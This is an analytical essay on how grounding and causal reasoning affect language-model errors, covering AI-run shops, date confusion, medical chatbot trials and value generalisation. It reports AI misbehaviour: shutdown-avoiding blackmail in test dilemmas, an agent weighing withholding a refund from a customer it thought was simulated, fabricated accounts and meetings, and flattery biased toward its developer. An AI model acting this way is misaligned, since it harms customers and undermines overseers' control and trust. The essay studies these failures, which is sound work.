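*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect in language models. Models were more likely to make mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes, and larger models were no less affected. The paper suggests that they are continuing the most likely text, and a transcript full of errors probably comes from someone who will make more. A model that acts on this prediction is likely to do the next step of its task badly, even though the prediction is reasonable.

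### Treatments that go to the sickest patients

Records of decisions can also give a learner the wrong idea of what an action does, even before the learner has chosen any actions itself. Ortega and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from a model's delusions about its own actions. The usual example is a drug that doctors give mostly to the sickest patients. In the invented figures below, the drug reduces deaths among both severe and mild cases.

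| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

A learner that sees only the bottom row will conclude that the drug kills people. Half of all the patients are severe cases, so the correct comparison gives severe and mild cases equal weight:

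P(death | do(drug)) = ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.05 = 17.5%

P(death | do(no drug)) = ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.10 = 25%.

The same table shows how the two problems differ. Suppose a model recommends the drug and then conditions on its own recommendation. Because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severe cases, it raises its estimate that this patient is a severe case from 50% to 80%. If it treats the recommendation as an intervention, the estimate stays at 50%. But if the records leave out severity, the model still cannot tell from them that the drug works.

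*FlatASCEND* (2026) describes a network that generates sequences of events like those in clinical records. The network reproduced some drug effects correctly, but it linked insulin to higher blood sugar, because doctors prescribe insulin to people whose blood sugar is high. It also got the direction of steroids' effect in sepsis wrong, probably because doctors give steroids to sicker patients.

A chatbot is unlikely to make the mistake about insulin, since plenty of text explains what insulin does. Language models also learn from other people's interventions, because they read reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a drug. Confounding is more of a danger for questions that nobody has tested or explained, such as whether an unusual combination of drugs suits a particular kind of patient. According to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*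 (2026), earlier studies found that models could recall known causes but were poor at inferring new ones from statistics. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and today's models are far more capable.

Language models may also get the correlations wrong. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' knowledge of real-world statistics with large population surveys and found large, consistent differences. Bad advice from a model could therefore come from confounded records or from wrong statistics, and users can't tell which from the advice alone.

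Researchers who have the records can try to recover what is missing. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) uses experts' annotations to capture factors that the learned summary of a patient leaves out. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) proposes showing decision-makers two patients who look alike on paper but received different treatment, and asking why. If the recorded facts match, the answer has to involve something nobody recorded.

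### Coping with changed circumstances

A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a new treatment can't rely on correlations from the old ward. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses this example to explain a theorem that an agent with one goal that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model is a diagram of which variables directly affect which, along with the probabilities. A later theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that achieve many goals in a single environment.

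The theorem covers changes that set or shift one variable regardless of the others, such as curing everyone's fever or making a thermometer read two degrees high. It also covers random mixtures of these changes, and the agent may know which change has happened. The agent's regret, δ, is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. If δ is zero in every altered environment, an observer can use the agent's decisions to recover the exact causal model of everything that affects the score. If δ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the observer may miss some weak causal links.

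The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a forecaster bets at even odds on whether a patient will recover, and an observer wants to know p, the chance of recovery with a new drug. The observer describes a ward where a perfect cure goes to a random share q of the patients and the rest take the drug. The overall chance of recovery is q + (1 − q)p, and a good forecaster will start betting on recovery once this passes ½. If the forecaster switches at q = 0.2, then

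p = (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375.

Richens and Everitt's proof covers only tasks like this one, in which the decision doesn't affect the environment. That includes making a forecast but not choosing a treatment. The proof also requires that the best decision depend on the environment, and it may not hold in rare, finely balanced cases. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions change the environment.

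The theorem implies that a system that knows only the correlations from one ward can't cope with every such change, but it doesn't show that any particular kind of training produces a causal model. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data doesn't determine the causal relationships, no agent can learn them from it. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may have learned only part of the causal model.

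### When the errors disappear

If the boxes had glass fronts, the imitator could see the prize and would learn nothing more from its own pick. Conditioning on the pick and intervening on it would then give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect delusions to be negligible wherever the observations reveal enough about the hidden factor. In the Maxwell example, the user could provide that information by pasting in the first page of the paper. *WhatIf* (2026), which is about robots that handle objects, adds that records must also include the alternatives. In the box example, if the expert never opens the wrong box, the records won't show the frog inside it.

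When a factor is hidden from the model, developers can train the model to treat its own actions as interventions. In the method that Ortega and colleagues propose, the model makes a choice, and an expert who knows the hidden factor then reveals the better one. Training makes the expert's choice more probable, but the model must continue from its own choice. It learns from this that its own choices are not evidence about the hidden factor.

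This requires an expert who is available during training. A recording isn't enough, because the rest of it no longer applies once the model departs from what the expert did. Later methods can learn from recordings by making assumptions about the hidden factor. Some of the methods in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) assume that the factor stays the same throughout a task. Other methods, according to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), typically assume that its influence is limited in time or adds to the expert's actions.

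Training a model on the results of its own actions doesn't require an expert. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, and the other five varied. The experts knew the whole code, so the lock always opened in the recordings. When the network tried the lock itself, it set the last five switches by guesswork and still predicted success. The researchers then retrained it on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. Retraining removed most of its false confidence, and a measure of the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But retraining didn't provide the code, so the network opened the lock only slightly more often, 17% of the time instead of 16%.

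Douglas and colleagues suggest that the later training of language models may work in the same way, but they didn't test full-scale models. The experiments on confidence give some reason to doubt this, because the overconfident models had already been through such training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. One possible reason is that reviewers often can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge, whereas it was always clear whether the padlock had opened.

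An agent that uses tools can sometimes check a guess by acting on it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that running code or changing a database counts as an intervention if the agent's decision alone sets the variable, independently of its usual causes. For example, an agent that suspects a setting is crashing a program can change the setting and run the program again. Asking itself the same question in different words isn't an intervention, because the answer comes from the same process that produced the guess.

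## Do deployed models make errors that better grounding would prevent?

Douglas and colleagues designed their padlock task so that they would know why the network failed, but mistakes by models in everyday use are harder to explain. A model that gives bad advice may have a poor grasp of the world, but it may also have lacked a fact, learned in training to please people, or stuck with the first option that worked. Often the best way to identify the cause is to see which changes stop the mistake.

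### A model that rejected the date

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date. It replied that the year was still 2024. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts how Karpathy then showed it news articles, images and search results. Gemini called them AI-generated fakes and listed supposed giveaways in the images. Karpathy eventually noticed that the model's search tool was off. Once he turned it on, Gemini looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised.

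Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* says the model's knowledge ends in January 2025. Gemini 2.5, an earlier model, also got the current date wrong. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the ordinary web version gave the right date while the version for developers gave the date as May 2024. Another user suggests that the web version was right because it has tools for looking up the date.

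In February 2026, users published examples of Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning about current events. Even with search results in its context, the model described news reports as satire or an alternate reality and raised the possibility that it was being tested. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main harm was wasted computation.

The likely explanation is the training text. People wrote nearly all of it before 2025, so a passage set in November 2025 was almost certainly a forecast, a story or a hypothetical. A model that learned this pattern would by default treat a conversation with such a date as probably not real.

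Bayes' rule shows how that starting point can survive good evidence. Suppose the model considers three possibilities, with invented starting probabilities:

- The date is real (0.1%).
- The conversation is ordinary fiction (98.9%).
- Somebody is staging a careful deception or test (1%).

Suppose also that a convincing news article is 20 times less likely to turn up in ordinary fiction than in reality, but that a careful forger produces articles as convincing as real ones. After n articles,

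P(real | n articles) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.989 × (1/20)ⁿ + 0.01).

| Articles shown | Real | Ordinary fiction | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 81.8% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 18.4% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 89.9% |

The articles quickly rule out ordinary fiction, but a good forgery would look the same as real articles. The probability that the date is real would never pass 1/11, or about 9%, however many articles Karpathy showed. Most of the probability moves to the possibility that the articles were staged, which fits the accusations of fakery.

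A search the model runs itself is better evidence, because a forger would have to produce convincing answers to questions the model chose. If a forger could manage that one time in a hundred, the odds would go from 10 to 1 against the date being real to 10 to 1 in favour. But some distrust of the search tool is reasonable, since developers do test agents with simulated tools.

The arithmetic in this example is correct, but the starting probabilities are wrong. They reflect how often such dates were real in the training text, when they should reflect how often such dates are real in conversations with users. Google released the model about ten months after its knowledge cutoff, so anyone who used it after the release was writing in late 2025 or later. If the model had started at 90% for real and 5% for each alternative, a single article would have raised the 90% to about 94%.

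The model's concept of the year 2025 seems fine. It lacked access to the current date, and it also failed to account for people using a model long after its training text ends. Telling it the date solves the first problem but may not solve the second. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts that data. The gap between the training data and the present also grows as a model ages. In June 2026, Google still listed January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to a copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026).

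The published examples cover Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, and don't show whether later models share the problem.

### When the suspicion is right

A model that suspects it is being tested may be right. Lukas Petersson is a co-founder of Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real and simulated businesses. His *Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated shop in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable considered withholding a refund for a faulty item. The model reasoned that the customer was simulated, which was true, and that nobody could be harmed.

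Petersson also demonstrated the opposite error. He copied the agent that runs a real shop in San Francisco, along with its history, and asked the copy whether it was in a simulation. It answered that it was running a real store. That was false, but the copy had the same records as the original, so it had little evidence that its situation was different.

If a real shop and a simulated copy send an agent identical inputs, no amount of grounding will let the agent tell which one it is dealing with. It can still act sensibly. Cheating a real customer does more harm than being needlessly honest with a simulated one, so an agent that is unsure should treat its customers as real.

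### A shop run by a language model

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop consisting of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices, message customers and ask people to restock the shelves. Its instructions, quoted in a post by the programmer Simon Willison, were to make a profit by stocking popular products.

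Claudius lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, it quoted prices without research and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

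Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers, so its average price fell by nearly 25%. An item that cost Claudius $8 and was priced at $10 would bring in about $7.52 on average, a loss of 48 cents. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius called it an excellent point and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

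Missing information can explain only some of these errors. A customer told Claudius that its $3 Coke Zero stood next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink free, but Claudius changed nothing. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. That fits the discounts well, but it doesn't explain why Claudius didn't agree to the Irn-Bru request, which would have pleased the customer and made $85.

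### The blue blazer

Claudius's strangest errors were about itself. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. Later it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

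When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius sent several emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. After offering this explanation, it returned to normal.

Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. The setup was misleading in some ways. For example, Claudius was told it was using email, but the messages went through Slack, a workplace chat service. Long conversations may also have contributed, and once Claudius had invented Sarah, its own words could have served as evidence for more inventions.

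Another possible explanation is that people with bodies wrote almost all the text about running shops. In that text, someone who signs a contract has usually met the other party, and someone who promises a delivery can usually carry a box. A model that predicts what a shopkeeper would write might apply these assumptions to itself. This is a plausible case of weak grounding, but the weakness was in the model's use of facts about itself, not in its concept of a blazer. Models generally state that they have no body when asked directly, as they did in Xu, Peng and colleagues' questionnaires.

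### What improved the shop

In Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had better tools. It could now always see how much it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

Anthropic names procedures as one of the most effective changes. When someone asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up its cost and delivery time before quoting either. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both were more realistic. To quote a realistic price for a tungsten cube, the model had to check what the cube had cost, but it didn't need a better concept of the cube.

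Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on them.

The newer models could still be naive. When an engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, both agents were ready to agree until an employee told them about a 1958 US law against onion futures. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the law either. Claudius responded more oddly to a report of shoplifting. It proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee who had reported them a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's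 minimum wage.

Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* also tested the system. Futurism reports that their machine started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Such failures reflect weak resistance to manipulation more than poor knowledge of retail. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful, so they behaved like a friend who wants to be nice.

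### Eggs without a stove

By 2026, Andon Labs considered vending machines too easy and had moved on to larger businesses. Its agent Luna had a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease to run a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired employees but made scheduling mistakes and large, unnecessary orders. Fortune (2026) describes a café where an agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without help.

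The clearest errors about physical things come from a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI running on Google's Gemini. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona's first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It also applied to the police for permission to put tables outside and attached a sketch of the street, which it had never seen.

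Weak sensorimotor grounding is a reasonable explanation for these errors. A person standing in the kitchen would see that there was no stove, and someone who had made a sandwich with tinned tomatoes would not order 22.5 kg of them for sandwiches. But text contains plenty of warnings about eggs in microwaves, and Gemini could almost certainly have repeated them if asked. The model probably had the information but didn't produce it unprompted, as in Chlapanis and colleagues' listing task.

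The sketch is different because the layout of a particular street can't be worked out from general knowledge, so the agent should have asked for a photograph. It either failed to notice that it lacked the information or treated an invented drawing as good enough.

Andon Labs later replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5, and Petersson describes a subtler mistake. Asked to justify the café's opening hours, GPT-5.5 analysed past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal, because there were no sales outside them. The café had never opened outside those hours. In terms of conditioning and intervention,

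P(sale at 7 a.m. | closed at 7 a.m.) = 0

whatever the demand is, while the decision depends on P(sale at 7 a.m. | do(open at 7 a.m.)). The records contain nothing about the second quantity. The café could find out by opening early for a week.

Petersson thinks the café was doing better under GPT-5.5, which was much harder to talk into discounts. Gemini had once agreed to 99% off. But Gemini was in charge during the publicity around the café's launch, so the comparison isn't controlled.

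### Practice or understanding?

Overall skill is easier to compare in simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with unreliable suppliers and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 finished with the best average balance, $11,182, in a version where three models competed. Competition lowers prices, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

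Petersson reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on the benchmark than the older Opus 4.7, which surprised his team. He attributes the drop to Anthropic's decision to remove training meant to develop business skills. If that is right, much of a model's success as a shopkeeper comes from practice at business tasks. A newer model with more general ability can be worse at running a shop, so failures there are weak evidence about its concepts in general.

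### Medical advice from chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten descriptions of everyday medical situations and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant. Participants imagined themselves in a situation, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Some first talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

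The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models and recorded what the models suggested in conversation with participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

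Participants who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole description, but mentioned one in only 69% of conversations with participants. Participants then named one less than 35% of the time. By this rough measure, more than half of the drop from 95% to under 35% came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition.

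Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The earlier loss came partly from information people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in 9 of those 16 the person never added more symptoms. Nobody had told them which details mattered, and a doctor would have asked for the missing ones.

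The models also made their own mistakes. Two people sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous type of bleeding around the brain. A model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

### Grounding or communication?

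The models had useful medical knowledge, since they named relevant conditions when given all the facts. The failure was mostly in communicative grounding, which happens between speakers. The person knew about the headache but didn't realize that its sudden onset was important. Although the model's training text had covered the importance of sudden onset, the model didn't always find out whether the headache had started suddenly.

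A trial with medical students supports this interpretation. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. Students know which symptoms to report and can judge whether a suggestion makes sense. The two trials used different cases and questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training.

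Communication can't explain all the errors, because even with the full description, the models chose the wrong level of care about 44% of the time. Guessing among the five options would have been right 20% of the time. Models may learn from text to identify possible diseases better than they learn to judge how long a person can safely wait. But some of the errors may have been small, since choosing a neighbouring level of care also counted as wrong.

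Bean and colleagues tried replacing the human participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and in 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Their scores hardly predicted how real people did, so a developer who relied on simulated patients would have missed the problem.

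The trial ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether the people using them will do better. Asking more questions might reduce the first loss, but to reduce the second, a model would have to tell people plainly which possibility matters most.

### Stating the right rule and breaking it

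Claudius agreed that its discounts made no sense and then went back to them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of gap between knowing and doing in a simpler setting. A model had 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a set of coloured buttons, each with its own average reward. It had to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

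A well-known rule for this problem, called UCB, gives each button a score. In its standard form the score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is how often the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that after 20 presses, green has paid 0.6 on average over 12 presses, and blue paid 0.4 the one time the player pressed it. Green scores about 1.31 and blue about 2.85, so the rule picks blue. A button that nobody has pressed gets an infinite bonus, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

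Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and then press a button. The model identified the right button in its written reasoning 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (64% in the paper's introduction). Overall, the model worked out the right button and pressed it on about 18% of turns.

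With ten buttons, the model typically tried only six or seven of them in 50 presses. The smallest version, Gemma 2 2B, tried four. When one button was repeated often enough in the record of past presses, the 2B model chose it 96% of the time regardless of the reward, compared with 14% for the 27B model. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to training on text, where a pattern that has repeated many times usually continues.

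The larger model failed to explore, which is a narrower problem than "knowing but not doing" suggests. The right choice can differ from the best of the tried buttons only while some button remains untried. When the researchers made the model try every button first, it came close to UCB's performance, so it could use information about the buttons quite well once it had it.

The model needed practice at exploring, but the practice didn't have to come from its own actions. Grounding through interaction might help because a model that has only read about exploration has never missed a good reward by settling too early. Reinforcement learning on the game did make the 2B model explore more, and a bonus for trying new buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. But training it to copy records of UCB's play worked about as well as UCB itself. Copying doesn't mislead the model here because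 UCB uses only the displayed rewards, which the model can also see.

### Does the gap persist in current models?

Schmied and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 models, which date from 2024 and are small by current standards. They expect their findings to apply to larger models but did not test this, so the 87% and 21% figures may not hold for today's systems.

More recently, Gemini was running a radio station for Andon Labs when a listener requested a song strongly associated with Nazi marching, and it played the song. The company then copied the station's history and gave several models the same request 25 times each. Petersson reports that Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Gemini sometimes mentioned the song's history and the need for care in its reasoning, then played it anyway.

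The radio test concerns judgment rather than exploration, so it isn't a retest of the button game. It does suggest that language models can avoid a gap between stated concerns and actions. All four models learned from text about the Second World War, but two of them refused every time, most likely because of differences in later training.

GPT-5.5's analysis of the café's opening hours looks more like the button game, because the model favoured the only option with any data. But its reasoning was also wrong, so the error wasn't a failure to follow a rule it had correctly worked out. A single incident can't show how often this happens.

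### Sorting the errors by their remedies

The remedy for an error is some evidence of its cause, but a good procedure can make up for many different weaknesses. People have tried some of the remedies below, and the others are untested but likely to work.

| Error | Remedy | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Selling tungsten cubes below cost | Display the purchase price and require a check | Missing context |
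| Repeated discounts | Firmer instructions | Training to please |
| Missed conditions in medical conversations | Ask for the missing symptoms and rank the possibilities | Poor communication |
| Untried buttons | Require the model to try each one | Poor exploration |
| Unexamined opening hours | Open at other times and compare sales | Poor exploration and causal reasoning |
| Eggs without a stove | List the equipment or show the agent the kitchen | Missing context, perhaps weak sensorimotor grounding |
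| Rejecting the date | State the date and let the model search | Poor picture of its own situation |
| Claiming to wear a blazer | Unknown | Probably a poor picture of its own situation |

None of these errors suggests a lack of referential grounding. When Gemini denied that it was 2025, its claim was false, but it still referred to the year 2025. The errors most likely to reflect weak grounding of other kinds are those about the model's own date and body, and those about a kitchen the agent couldn't see.

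"Missing context" also overlaps with grounding more than the table suggests. A human manager who walks into a café can see that it has no stove. An agent that works through text learns this only if someone thinks to mention it or the agent asks. Cameras and better records would supply many such facts, but they would not have prevented the Coke Zero error, because a customer had already told Claudius about the free fridge.

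## What philosophical errors does weak grounding invite?

Claudius's discounts caused visible losses, so Anthropic could change the setup and see whether the losses stopped. A mistaken view about whether lobsters suffer, or about what counts as manipulating someone, may never have such a visible effect. A system with weak grounding could therefore hold such a view and act on it for a long time without any result that reveals the mistake.

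Six kinds of error seem especially likely. People make versions of all of them too, even though nearly everyone who reasons about pain has felt it.

### Mistaking facts about words for facts about things

Suppose someone asks a language model whether lobsters feel pain. People write much more about pain in dogs than in lobsters, and they associate pain with whimpering, limping and trips to the vet. A model could learn that the word "pain" fits badly with "lobster" and answer that lobsters don't feel pain. But the weak association only reflects how people write, and it would be just as weak if lobsters felt severe pain without showing it in ways people recognize.

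Philosophers made this kind of mistake long before computers. In the 11th century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, that it is greater to exist in reality than only in the mind, and that God must therefore exist. Immanuel Kant replied, roughly, that nobody can define a thing into existence.

The best defence of language models is that their training text also contains evidence, such as reports of experiments on whether crustaceans guard their wounds or leave a good shelter to avoid electric shocks. A model that weighs those reports is reasoning about lobsters, even though it has never encountered one. And much of what philosophers study about a concept like justice is how it relates to other concepts. The danger is that a model answers from association when it could have used evidence. Chlapanis and colleagues' listing experiment is weak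 evidence that models tend to do this.

### A consistent set of views from a bad start

Many philosophers go back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising whichever seems weaker until the two fit. They call the result reflective equilibrium. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this process as a typical way to work out how a concept applies to unfamiliar cases.

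A set of views can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Some 17th-century followers of René Descartes believed that only beings with a rational soul can feel, and that animals have no such soul. They explained a kicked dog's yelp, an apparent counterexample, as the noise of a machine.

More yelps wouldn't correct this view, just as more news articles didn't convince Gemini of the date. If an unfeeling machine would yelp exactly as a suffering dog would, someone who starts at 9 to 1 against animal pain stays at those odds after hearing the yelps. In a field with good tests, ten independent observations might each be three times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Together they would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so people who started with quite different odds would soon agree.

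A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* warned against defining good philosophy partly by reflective equilibrium, citing criticism by Peter Singer and others. Singer worried that many moral intuitions are left over from discarded religions and outdated customs, so a theory that fits them will contain the same mistakes.

People face this problem too, and they have still abandoned some bad starting points. Biologists found that dogs' nervous systems are much like ours, which made the machine theory harder to believe. And if a theory implies that burns don't hurt, anyone who has touched a hot stove has a reason to reject it. A model trained on text can use its millions of reports of burns in the same way. But if its reasoning leads it to conclude that all the reports are mistaken, it can't discover the error by feeling a burn itself.

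### Extending honesty to new cases

A used-car seller might truthfully mention that the engine passed its inspection, knowing that the gearbox is about to fail. A system that had learned honesty as "never state a falsehood" would classify this as honest, though most buyers would disagree. Language models are trained on many accounts of such sales and can recognize the deception. It is less clear what they would do in situations nobody has written about. For example, a future system might be able to predict how each of a thousand true sentences would change a particular person's beliefs, and would have to decide which ones it could honestly use.

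Carlsmith uses "schmonesty" to name a somewhat inhuman version of honesty that agrees with honesty in most cases and differs in a few. Carlsmith thinks one job of philosophy is to decide how to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that AI systems will have to do a lot of this. They need both the ability and the disposition to extend concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith expects the ability to come eventually with general intelligence, and thinks the disposition is the harder part.

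There may also be no objectively correct extension. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may care how an AI system reasons about this even if no single answer is right, so Carlsmith asks for "human-like" rather than correct philosophy. But people differ in how they reason as well as in what they value, so somebody would still have to choose whose reasoning the system should follow.

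Carlsmith worries most about manipulation. Philosophers have no good account of what makes some emotional appeals manipulative and others not. A very capable system would constantly face new versions of this question, and asking people wouldn't always help, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might not be time. The system might also know that one wording of the question would get a yes and another a no, so even asking could be manipulative.

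Human feedback is a weak form of grounding for the concept of manipulation. People who notice that an answer is manipulating them complain, but people who don't notice may rate it highly. A model trained on those ratings could learn a concept of manipulation that covers only the attempts people detect.

Carlsmith argues, in reply to the general worry, that a concept only has to work in the cases a system meets. A system that only avoids lying is less likely to seek out strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Unusual cases also often matter less. Someone who values life may not need to know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive. The worst things an AI system could do, such as killing people or lying about its motives, are easy to recognise as wrong.

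People also extend concepts in ways that they or their descendants later reject. Slave-owning societies, for instance, applied the concept of property to human beings.

### Do trained values carry over?

Experiments on Anthropic's models provide some evidence about disposition. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

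Training the model on examples in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked at least as well with much less data. About 3 million tokens of this advice brought the rate down to around 1%, while examples resembling the test took 85 million tokens to do the same. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, automated audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

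In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't designed to address blackmail. Improvements from training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the same examples of good behaviour can teach different values. They gave identical fine-tuning to two models that had previously trained on documents describing different intended values, and the models generalised differently. The examples were compatible with both sets of values, and the earlier documents supplied the inductive bias.

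Other findings are less encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Their trained models also gave different answers about Claude's beliefs and their own. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans includes an example in which Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

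Trained values evidently carry over sometimes, and training that includes reasons seems to help. But nobody doubts that blackmail is wrong, so these tests don't show how a model would extend a concept to a case that puzzles people. Evidence on those cases is mostly expert opinion. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (2025) considered whether to trust the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection or those a median human would reach. Hubinger called it "a pretty close call" and leaned towards Claude, but was still very worried about future systems.

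### Goals from an outdated picture of the world

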